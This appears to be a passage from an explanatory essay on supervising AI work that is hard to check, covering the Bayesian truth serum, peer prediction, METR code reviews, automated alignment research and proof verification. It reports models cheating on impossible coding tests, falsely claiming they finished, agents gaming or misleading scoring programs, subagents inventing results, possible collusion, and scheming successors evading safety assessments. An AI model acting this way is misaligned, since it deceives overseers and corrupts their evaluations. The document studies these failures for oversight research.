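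The human figure applies only to pairs chosen because someone had a strong preference. Before discussion or selection, a researcher's preference matched those of the other discussion pair only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement was 49% after discussion, so discussion alone didn't help. Among strongly confident judgments, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, though from only 65 comparisons. Requiring a gap of two points added about another 15 percentage points.

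The recorded discussions help explain the disagreements. Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort the causes.

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| One didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| They had different expectations about what would happen | 23% |
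| They weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently | 21% |
| Other | 19% |

Careful reading and a literature search could resolve many of these disagreements. An experiment might later settle those about expectations, such as how well a technique will work on new models. For the 21% who weighed the same qualities differently, there may be no fact that would settle the disagreement.

Accuracy on TASTE measures a model's agreement with particular researchers from only two organisations, so a model could score well without judging proposals well. When models saw examples of earlier preferences, their explanations often relied on shortcuts such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

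### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Other methods try to reward good answers without saying in advance what they are. Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed one called the Bayesian truth serum in 2004, for surveys about opinions and private behaviour. Each respondent gives an answer and also estimates what percentage of people will give each possible answer. The answer's score is

$$\log \frac{\text{share of people who gave it}}{\text{share the group predicted}}.$$

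The group's prediction is the geometric mean of the individual estimates, so estimates of 10% and 40% combine to 20%. If 30% of people give an answer and the group predicted 20%, the answer scores log(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, using natural logarithms. If there is only one other possible answer, 70% of people gave it and the group predicted about 80%, so it scores −0.13.

The rule favours answers that are more common than reviewers predicted, not simply unusual ones. Suppose reviewers are asked whether an odd proposal is promising, and all begin by thinking it equally likely that 30% or 10% of them will like it. A reviewer who likes it treats her own opinion as evidence for the higher figure. By Bayes' rule, that figure now has a probability of 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10) = 75%, so she expects 25% of reviewers to say yes. A reviewer who dislikes it expects about 19%. If the true share is 30%, their combined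 prediction is about 20%, so "yes" is more common than they predicted.

Each reviewer can work out the average score to expect from either answer.

| Reviewer's real opinion | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Promising | +0.12 | −0.07 |
| Not promising | −0.20 | +0.01 |

Both reviewers do best by answering honestly, even though they expect most reviewers to say no. If the foundation instead paid reviewers for agreeing with the majority, the reviewer who liked the proposal would have a reason to lie.

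Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method with questionnaires that asked people which names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented, but the scoring formula did not use information about which ones. In the first experiment, with 133 people, some competed for $25 prizes based on their truth-serum scores, while others had the same chance of $25 by lottery. Those competing on scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items and about as many of the real ones. This remained true when the researchers also paid 10 cents for every item a person claimed to recognise.

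In another experiment, people paid according to their scores, with no explanation, gradually claimed fewer invented items. In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Pickard also reports that the method made answers more honest in large online surveys, where the honest answers were known in aggregate but not for each person.

These results are encouraging because real people don't meet the theory's assumptions. The theory treats respondents as perfect Bayesian reasoners with the same starting beliefs, and it shows only that answering honestly is the best strategy if everyone else is honest too.

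The method also rewards people for answering honestly, whether or not they are right. A related method treats the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that beats the group's prediction of its popularity by the most, as the one most likely to be true. Suppose 60% of people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The 40% who know that it is Harrisburg also know that many people get this wrong, so the group might predict that only 20% will say no. "No" then wins with a score of log(0.40/0.20) = 0.69, although most people said yes.

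Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity* points out that the method doesn't require anyone to learn the truth later, so people could apply it to almost anything, including moral questions. But the method gets the right answer about Philadelphia because the people who are right know something the others don't. A false rumour that has spread further than people realise would also be surprisingly popular. On a moral question, it is unclear whether the people with the surprisingly popular view know more or are just more numerous than expected.

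### Peer prediction between language models

Peer prediction rewards an answer if it helps to predict other participants' answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies this method to language models. Several models answer a question, and a separate model, which may be much weaker, estimates how likely each answer is.

For example, the weak model might assign a 25% chance to model B giving a certain answer, then raise this to 50% after reading model A's answer. Model A then scores log(0.50/0.25) = 0.69. The method repeats this for every pair of models and averages the results. A random answer should score about zero because it contains no information about the others, and a misleading answer can score below zero.

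The idea is that the truth is what honest, well-informed answers have in common. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start with the same beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no model gains by being the only one to lie. No other equilibrium gives the models a higher reward on average. If their beliefs differ, this still holds approximately for a large and varied enough group.

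They also fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Training it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores then restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the model that made the predictions had only 135 million parameters. Training on the judgments of a model with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

In a separate comparison, AI judges were worse than random guessing at recognising deceptive models between 5 and 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold, and it worked better as the gap grew. One likely reason is that a predictor only has to detect how answers relate to each other, without having to work out whether an answer is right, as a judge must.

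This is some of the best evidence that a very weak supervisor can get honest answers from a strong model. But the training restored accuracy that earlier training had suppressed. Peer prediction had little effect on models that nobody had taught to deceive, so there is little sign that it corrects honest mistakes. The training experiment also used four copies of the same model, and only one was told to lie. Qiu and colleagues leave open what happens if several models collude.

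Reviewers could collude without lying about any particular paper. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that choose papers by the number of references, which would make their decisions consistent but not correct. Suppose half the papers have long reference lists. If reviewers approve exactly those papers, each report raises the predicted chance of the next one from 50% to 100% and scores 0.69. If they instead give honest opinions that agree 75% of the time, the average score is 0.13. The proof that honest reporting scores best doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a participant can report only its opinion or a disguised version of it. For language models, a shared writing style or a popular misconception could play the same role as the reference list.

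### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

One proposal for judging forecasts of events decades away is reciprocal scoring, which scores forecasters on how well they predict each other's forecasts (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, *Reciprocal Scoring*, 2021). Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might reward accuracy. If every team expects the others to aim for the truth, the best way to match them is to work out the truth too.

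Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could be checked. Forecasters scored this way were about as accurate as forecasters scored on the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), the reciprocal-scoring group also spent as much time on the questions and consulted as many sources as the group scored on outcomes. A second study used reciprocal scoring for estimates that could not be checked against outcomes, so it shows how to use the method but not whether it works.

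*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* also notes that the accuracy study wasn't quite a test of reciprocal scoring. Its design was closer to proxy scoring, which uses a separate estimate in place of the outcome.

Reciprocal scoring gives a forecaster a weaker incentive to find the truth when she knows something that the others don't. Suppose she has good evidence that a disaster has a 20% chance of happening, but she expects the others to say 3%. If her penalty is the squared difference from their median, she expects to lose 0.17² = 0.029 by saying 20% and nothing by saying 3%. She would have to convince the others before she could expect to say 20% without a penalty, whereas the truth serum would at least give her a reason to report her real opinion.

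In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters predict each other's judgments, for the questions that are hardest to score. These include long-range scenarios and the likely effects of measures to prevent human extinction. The method probably produces more careful forecasts than asking for unscored opinions. But if top forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, a forecaster who predicts that average gets a good score whether or not a war follows.

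### Checking a model's answers against each other

An overseer can also check a model's answers against each other. If a model gives a 30% chance that a reservoir will run dry by 2040 and a 20% chance that it will do so by 2050, the overseer can tell right away that at least one figure is wrong, because a reservoir that runs dry by 2040 has also run dry by 2050.

The size of a contradiction can set a minimum for the error. Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 55% chance of not happening, which add up to 115%. Lowering both by 7.5 percentage points, to 52.5% and 47.5%, reduces the total squared error by about 0.011 whether or not the event happens, so the original error must be at least that large.

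Baig and colleagues ran a check of this kind by swapping the order of the two proposals. The order should make no difference, but some models changed the probability they gave to a preference by as much as 25 percentage points. The models that changed more also tended to agree less with the researchers, even though each model's final answer averaged both orders. Consistency was therefore a useful sign of a model's quality, and checking it required no human judgments.

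*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a model to forecast events made its long-term predictions more consistent. This is a good sign, but consistent predictions can still be wrong. For example, a model that gives every disaster a probability of zero is perfectly consistent. If developers reward consistency directly, a model may learn to repeat the same mistaken view in every answer.

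### Errors that everyone shares

If a question has a right answer and judges make their mistakes independently, how often they agree is evidence of how accurate they are. On yes-or-no questions, two judges who are each right 80% of the time will both be right 64% of the time and both be wrong 4% of the time, so they will agree 68% of the time. An overseer who sees them agree 68% of the time could work backwards and estimate their accuracy at 80%.

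But if both judges always make the same mistakes, they agree 100% of the time and are still right only 80% of the time. Agreement increases as their mistakes become more alike, so an overseer who looks only at agreement would trust the judges more when their judgments provide less independent evidence.

Almost any of these methods would have led to approval of the drugs in the CAST trial. Before the trial, most cardiologists expected the drugs to save lives and knew that their colleagues did too, so they would have agreed with each other, predicted each other's answers well, and given consistent reasons. The truth serum might have highlighted a few doubters if there were more of them than people expected, but it could not have shown that they were right.

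Models trained on much the same text are likely to share mistakes. In TASTE, models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. With the question visible, several models could have agreed for the same bad reason. Asking more copies of one model adds even less independent evidence, because their answers and their predictions of each other's answers come from the same training.

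### What disagreement can prove

When two judges give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 23% of such questions, their average error rate is at least 11.5%, however closely their mistakes are related. It could be higher, because judges can also agree on a wrong answer. The 11.5% minimum would apply to the 2021 NeurIPS committees if every paper had one right decision. Under the same assumption, the 47% disagreement in TASTE's unselected preferences would imply an average error rate of at least 23.5%.

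Carelessness is also easier to detect than a shared mistake. Someone who answers at random gives answers that don't help predict other people's, and someone who claims to know everything will claim to know things that don't exist. The foundation could send an AI system the same proposal twice under different titles, change the order of the list, and add a proposal that relies on an invented method. It can run these tests without knowing which proposals are best, and a system that fails them is unfit to rank the real proposals.

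Deliberate lying is harder too, because a system has to keep its false answers consistent with everything else it says. Under peer prediction, it also needs other systems to tell compatible lies, which is difficult if the systems can't communicate and come from different developers, but less so if they share the same training.

Even after the foundation has removed the careless and contradictory reviewers, it may not want the rest to agree completely. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if a committee will make mistakes, variation can be better than consistency, because it prevents the same kind of work from being rejected every time. A proposal that one panel of human reviewers rejects still has a chance with another. If every foundation used the same AI system to rank proposals, a project that the system undervalued would be ranked too low by all of them.

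## What AI systems do on work that is hard to check

Ranking grant proposals is an extreme case, because no part of the ranking can be checked against a known answer. Much of the work people give AI systems today is partly checkable. Programmers, for example, write automatic tests that run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. These tests are easy to run, but they don't show whether other people can understand the code or whether it fails on untested inputs.

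### Code that passes its tests

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken a human programmer between 20 minutes and four hours. According to METR's *Research Update* (2025), the model's code passed all of the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of the submissions and found that the projects could not have used any of them unchanged, including the four that had passed the tests.

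All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or poor documentation. One passed the tests used for grading without correctly doing what the task asked. METR roughly estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time a task had taken the original programmers. The model couldn't see the grading tests, which made them hard to cheat. METR discarded several runs in which the model found the human solution online.

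The projects' maintainers, not METR's researchers, decide which changes to accept. For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three other projects. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written each one. The changes were attempts at 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, and 265 had passed its tests.

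To measure how consistent the maintainers were, METR showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They would have accepted only 68% of these. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their test pass rate, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. Some of these were badly written, and others broke a different part of the program or didn't solve the problem.

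The models had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually get comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study dates from 2025. Acceptance rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, which is weak evidence that the gap was growing. But this difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at release.

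The tests rarely rejected good work. Maintainers reviewed failed attempts at 27 of the problems and found a good solution to only one. But the tests also passed some bad work. An overseer can safely discard what fails, but she still has to read what passes, which can use up the time she hoped to save. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI.

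### Research with a score to improve

AI systems can do some kinds of research well if a computer can score each attempt. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten ways that language models misbehave, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to talk them out of their safety rules. For each, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced the problem in a small model. Each attempt trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program then scored it on three to five benchmarks.

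A method's score on a benchmark is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The program combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third gets a total of zero. It also excluded any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

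The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for flattery) and 96% (for exploiting flaws in a reward). They also helped for all ten problems on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered, because the gains didn't carry over when the agents had only one to improve. A method has fewer ways to raise four different imperfect measures at once than to raise just one.

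Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each. The comparison favours the agents for two reasons. The researchers couldn't see their results and try again, and the agents typically tried about 150 methods per problem, where the best of 150 noisy scores tends to be partly luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

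Wen, Qiu and colleagues also used a numerical target in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, where agents looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weaker model's supervision. They report that the agents outperformed human researchers.

### Research without a score

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse on research questions that had no score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent, with six days and $3,000 to spend on running the model. People who had written the original papers then graded the results as if they were submissions to NeurIPS, the conference whose committees often disagreed.

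The agents set up the computers, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault themselves. But the papers they wrote scored 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections.

One of the questions was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. The agent tried six approaches and abandoned all of them within 14 hours, after small experiments that mostly used artificial changes to the data. It still had about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent finished with more than half of its budget unspent.

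Both agents could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never accepted one. It found many of the flaws that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI systems may be better at judging research than at doing it. They can't be sure, because the reviewer wasn't tested on a good paper. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right.

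The study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI system had written what they were reading. Some of the researchers who led it are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. However, they released the reviews so that others can check their conclusions, and repeating one question with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results. The agents also did better in one respect than sceptics might expect. They did not get stuck on technical errors, though nine of eleven colleagues had predicted before the experiment that they would.

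These studies don't isolate the effect of having a score. They used different questions, and a paper for a leading conference is harder to produce than an improvement over an untrained model. Nobody has asked whether a conference would accept the methods that Chen's agents found. But it seems important that in the Anthropic study, people had already done the part that is hardest to check, which was choosing the problems and deciding which benchmarks would count as evidence of progress. The agents in the other study had to decide for themselves what would answer the question, and they did this badly.

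### Proofs with and without a machine check

Mathematics allows a closer comparison, because computers have checked some AI-generated proofs but not others. In February 2026, OpenAI published a model's attempts at ten research problems that mathematicians had set as a challenge. The proofs were in ordinary mathematical prose, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, the company first claimed that six were probably right, then withdrew that claim for one of them.

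OpenAI's next batch, in August, contained solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least ten years. This time it published complete proofs in Lean, the proof-checking program, and Quartz (2026) reports that they had no gaps. Mathematicians could concentrate on questions that Lean can't settle, such as how original the work was. Scientific American reports that one result from the same model, Astra, was less novel than it first appeared, because its key step combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called it "creative and at the same time elementary".

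On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model and sorted into 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. An independent panel of mathematicians advised on the release but did not endorse the findings. About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

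The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign, so the faulty argument presumably had no complete Lean version.

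The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. This is a poor estimate of the share that contain errors, because hardly anyone can have read hundreds of research papers in so short a time. OpenAI has said that the proofs without a Lean version may contain mistakes. For the proofs that have one, somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, as with the reported refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But a statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so Lean saves experts most of the reading.

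### Rewards from a rubric

No program like Lean can decide whether documentation is clear or a research plan is promising. To train AI systems on tasks like these, developers can write a rubric, a list of specific criteria with points for each. Another AI model marks each answer against the list, and the points become the reward in reinforcement learning.

METR's 2025 review shows why partial credit is useful. The researchers checked 15 submissions for five kinds of problem (in what the code did, its tests, its documentation, its formatting and its general quality) and accepted only those with none. All 15 failed. If developers had used this verdict as the reward, every submission would have scored 0, and training couldn't have favoured the better ones. With one point for each kind of problem avoided, six submissions would have scored 2, six would have scored 1 and three would have scored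 0.

The method depends on how well the AI judge grades the work. METR considers this an important open question, because the gap between passing tests and satisfying experts may close if AI judges can give useful rewards for things that tests miss.

Chen and colleagues provide some encouraging evidence, although they didn't train on a rubric directly. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. Petri, an automated audit, tested the trained model in conversations and scored its behaviour on all ten problems. Claude Sonnet 5 then used the scores to improve the data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, using about 2,400 examples. The released Claude Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

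The same kind of audit guided the search and measured the result, so part of the gain could come from behaviour that scores well on the audit without being better. Chen and colleagues tried to limit this by rejecting versions that refused more harmless requests or more often recognised that they were in a test. In their main experiments, the agents never optimised for Petri scores, but these scores also improved on almost all the problems.

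A rubric can fail even if the judge marks every item correctly. Suppose a reviewer lists one fatal flaw in a paper and nine small ones, and the rubric gives a point for fixing each. An agent that fixes only the small ones scores 90%, though the paper is still worthless. Something similar happened in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. The AI reviews included the flaws that the human graders thought most serious, but listed them among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all about the same weight.

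Developers can give a fatal flaw more points when grading if they know in advance what it will be. They often know this for routine code, but the worst flaw in an original research project may be one that nobody anticipated.

The judge can also be wrong about individual items. If it only counts tests, a model might get the point for adequate tests by writing many that check nothing. In the experiments with school mathematics, models trained to get an AI judge's approval learned to get it with wrong answers. A narrow question such as "does the code handle an empty input?" is harder to exploit than "is this solution correct?", but dividing a task into narrow questions makes it more likely that they miss something important.

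### When the task is impossible

Developers can measure one kind of dishonesty by giving a model a programming task that has no honest solution. An honest model would say that it can't do the task, so any code that appears to pass the tests must involve a trick. The test works like the invented names in the truth-serum questionnaires, because the tester knows that nobody can honestly claim success.

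*Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites results that two developers published about their own models. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed the task 29% of the time. The figures don't show which model is more honest, because one counts attempts to cheat and the other counts false reports. Both models now have successors.

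Few real tasks are impossible, but many are too hard for a particular model. Suppose a company gives a model 1,000 tasks, of which it can do 900, and it falsely claims success on 29% of the rest. It will report success 929 times, and 29 of those reports (3%) will be false. If it can do only 500 of the tasks, it will report success 645 times, and 145 of those reports (22%) will be false. The model is equally honest in both cases, but its reports are less reliable in the second because the work is harder. The rate for tasks that are merely too hard could be higher or lower than 29%, and measuring it requires someone who can tell whether the model succeeded.

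Agents cheated much less in the two research studies. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and records and found no serious attempt to make results look better than they were. The agents dropped their more impressive claims when experiments didn't support them. In five cases, a subordinate agent invented or misreported results, and the agent in charge caught it each time. These agents possibly cheated less because they could finish honestly by writing a paper about a negative result. An agent that must make an impossible test pass can't finish honestly unless admitting failure counts as an acceptable answer.

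In the Anthropic study, an AI monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods and confirmed cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent submitted the same model again hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described in its reasoning as "just a lottery". Ten methods copied the format of a benchmark in their training data, and eight tried to mislead the program that approved proposals. Some methods did more than one of these. None of the 39 was among the methods Chen and colleagues reported as the best.

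These agents often described the cheating openly in their reasoning, and Chen and colleagues point out that they weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Claude Opus 4.8 was both the agent and the monitor, so it may have failed to recognise some tricks as cheating. The real rate is therefore at least 2.4%.

### Estimating the errors nobody has found

The counts of faulty manuscripts and bad code are also minimums, because they include only mistakes that somebody noticed. A paper in which a reader finds no mistakes may still contain some.

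Two independent groups of readers could estimate how many errors they are both missing. Suppose two teams of mathematicians each read the same 100 manuscripts without talking to each other. The first team finds 12 errors, and the second finds 10, including 6 that the first team also found. The second team found half of the errors the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the errors, which would make the total about 20. Together the teams found 16, so about 4 remain.

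OpenAI could pay for a check like this on a sample of the manuscripts without Lean versions, and a software company could do the same with AI-written code. Both could publish the estimate alongside the number of errors found, which would be more informative than the developer's own assurance. The calculation assumes that errors the first team misses are no harder than others for the second team to find. If some errors are hard for every reader to find, both teams will miss them and the estimate will be too low. An AI system that has learned to satisfy human reviewers is likely to leave more such errors than a careless human author would.

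## Does the requisite variety objection return in full for these tasks?

If every reader misses the same errors, an overseer learns little from having the work read, and Ashby's objection seems to apply again. For tasks like these, the objection has four steps.

1. A weak overseer can control a more capable AI system because checking its work is much easier than doing it.
2. Some tasks have no efficient check.
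3. Those are the tasks where oversight matters most.
4. So on those tasks the overseer has to match the AI system's variety. She can't, and oversight fails exactly where people most need it.

Even if the first three steps are true, the fourth doesn't follow. Step 1 describes one way for a weak overseer to stay in control, and step 4 would follow only if that were the only way.

Step 4 is also wrong about what the overseer lacks, which is the ability to tell good work from bad. In Ashby's game, the regulator sees the disturbance before responding. Suppose the control room that faces 1,000 faults has 1,000 responses, but the operators' only instrument is a lamp that shows red or green. They can choose one response for red and one for green, so under Ashby's condition they still leave at least 1,000/2 = 500 different outcomes. The overseer is in a similar position. More responses wouldn't help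 her, and neither would being as clever as the AI system if the evidence needed to settle the question doesn't exist yet.

### How much a verdict tells the overseer

Step 2 divides tasks into those with an efficient check and those without, but many real checks are somewhere in between. Suppose half of an AI system's outputs are right, and an overseer accepts a share a of the right ones and a share b of the wrong ones. Her verdict then carries

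$$H\!\left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right) - \frac{H(a)+H(b)}{2}$$

bits of information about whether an output is right, where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$.

| Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Information in the verdict | Accepted outputs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.92 bits | 99% |
| 84% | 16% | 0.37 bits | 84% |
| 90% | 80% | 0.014 bits | 53% |
| 80% | 80% | 0 bits | 50% |

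These figures are calculated from Shannon's formula, not measured in a study. But the second row roughly matches the human debates about science-fiction stories, where judges chose the right answer 84% of the time.

Ashby himself relates his law to Shannon's theorem on how much error a correction channel can remove, in *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems*. Here the overseer is the correction channel, and without her there is one bit of uncertainty about whether each output is right. Her verdict removes 92% of that uncertainty in the first row and 1.4% in the third. The objection applies in full only in the last row, where she accepts right and wrong outputs equally often.

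An overseer's verdicts can also be worse than useless. An overseer who accepts 40% of right outputs and 60% of wrong ones provides 0.03 bits of information, as much as one who does the reverse. But if she acts on her verdicts, 60% of the outputs she lets through will be wrong. Training an AI system for her approval could put her in this position. She could fix the problem by reversing her verdicts, but she would need an answer key to know that she should.

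Measuring in bits also gives every mistake equal weight, as a simple rubric does, so a reviewer can score very well and still miss the one bug that destroys the database.

### Whether the tasks that matter most are the uncheckable ones

Plenty of high-stakes work can be checked well. For example, engineers can prove that the software in a pacemaker never sends two pulses too close together, provided someone has written the requirement down correctly. A lot of the work that can't be checked has low stakes, such as choosing a name for a pub. But step 3 has some merit, because an action that nobody can undo is both dangerous to get wrong and hard to test.

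*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues for step 3 using one especially important task, deciding whether a new AI system is safe enough to use. It considers a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Each generation of agents studies its successor and helps to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the successor isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). If that probability is high enough, the successor is used to study and help assess the next generation.

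Researchers can't put the successor in a position to do serious harm and see whether it does any. They have to rely on proxies, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these show about the successor. The paper calls this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning one that has no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong.

Combining the evidence is another such task, and it can go wrong even if every piece of research is sound. In the paper's example, ten research papers each give evidence that the successor isn't scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

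An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose researchers start with a 50% probability that the successor is scheming, and each of ten papers reports a result that is twice as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the probability of scheming falls below 0.1%. Now suppose that, after all ten results, there is still a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong and the papers are no evidence either way. The probability of scheming is then about 0.2 × 50% = 10%, a hundred times higher, even though a reviewer who checked each paper separately would find nothing wrong.

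A new ability can also undermine many papers at once. For example, if the successor learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable.

Human researchers make mistakes of both kinds, but according to the paper, those of AI agents will probably be harder to find. Agents that learn from people's approval will tend to make the mistakes that people miss. Agents will also make some mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers won't think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents also produce far more research than people can read carefully, and some of their arguments may eventually be too hard for anyone to follow.

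Science has often recovered from bad collective judgment. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory corrected them. But an overoptimistic safety assessment might go uncorrected until the AI system did the harm that the assessment had judged unlikely.

This is an argument about what could happen, and nobody has measured how often it does. It also covers only alignment research that rests on hard judgments. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith separates research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, the main question is whether a clear measurement improved. In "normal science", which for him includes mathematics, people ask whether a result is interesting, fits the data, predicts something new or follows from the proof. In "conceptual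 research", such as philosophy or thinking about the distant future, people can't rely mainly on experiments or proofs, so they have to evaluate an idea by thinking about it, and their record of reaching agreement this way is much weaker.

Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. AI systems could do this part first, in huge quantities. Some of that work could go into better ways of evaluating the conceptual part of the research, such as testing forms of AI-assisted oversight or studying how behaviour on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. He is also somewhat reassured that companies will meet similar evaluation problems in many profitable fields and will spend a lot to solve them. But the solutions may come too late, and a scheming system could do good work in those fields and bad work on alignment.

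Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is more hopeful still. In an earlier interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he reported that Anthropic's models had become much better behaved over six months of 2025, according to an automated audit. He calls the measurement very imperfect but the best available.

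Leike also concedes that his team worked on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 without much progress, and that he doesn't really know why. He describes work on current models as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce.

Leike's main reply is that people may not need to solve hard fuzzy tasks in general. They need an AI system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, and they could still read its work. Progress in several areas of this research is already measurable. A model that lacks judgment about which ideas are promising could try many of them, and researchers could have it replicate the most interesting results many times. Leike adds that decisions based on research taste take up very little of his team's time.

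A reader commenting on the essay questions whether people could find the judgments that need checking. When an agent writes code for an experiment, it also decides what to plot and which patterns to point out, so even work that looks routine involves fuzzy judgment throughout. The reader also argues that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that this stops working if one model or a few closely related ones do most of the research.

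The second objection applies to replication too. Ten repetitions by the same model will reveal a chance error, but not a bad choice of measurement that the model makes every time.

The time a judgment takes is also a poor guide to how much it matters. Choosing which benchmark to trust may take a researcher an hour but determine what a thousand agents do for the next year. So step 3 probably holds for some decisions within alignment research but not for most of the work around them.

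### Whether checking is generally easier than producing

How worrying those few decisions are depends partly on who is right in an older dispute between the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, who helped propose debate, and John Wentworth. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth suggests that most of their disagreement about AI comes from Christiano's belief that checking solutions is generally easy.

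Wentworth expects that if he researched his keyboard, desk chair or refrigerator, he would usually find that it was bad in some way he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. For example, a badly placed screen makes his neck sore, but he adjusts to the awkward angle without noticing and only later has to work out why it hurts. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI systems to get work with the same kind of unnoticed flaws.

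Christiano has argued from everyday experience that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one. A person who receives borderline work can also send it back. Someone who asks for a pile of sand over six inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. Christiano also points out that security holes are hard to find but usually easy to confirm once identified, and other AI systems could identify them.

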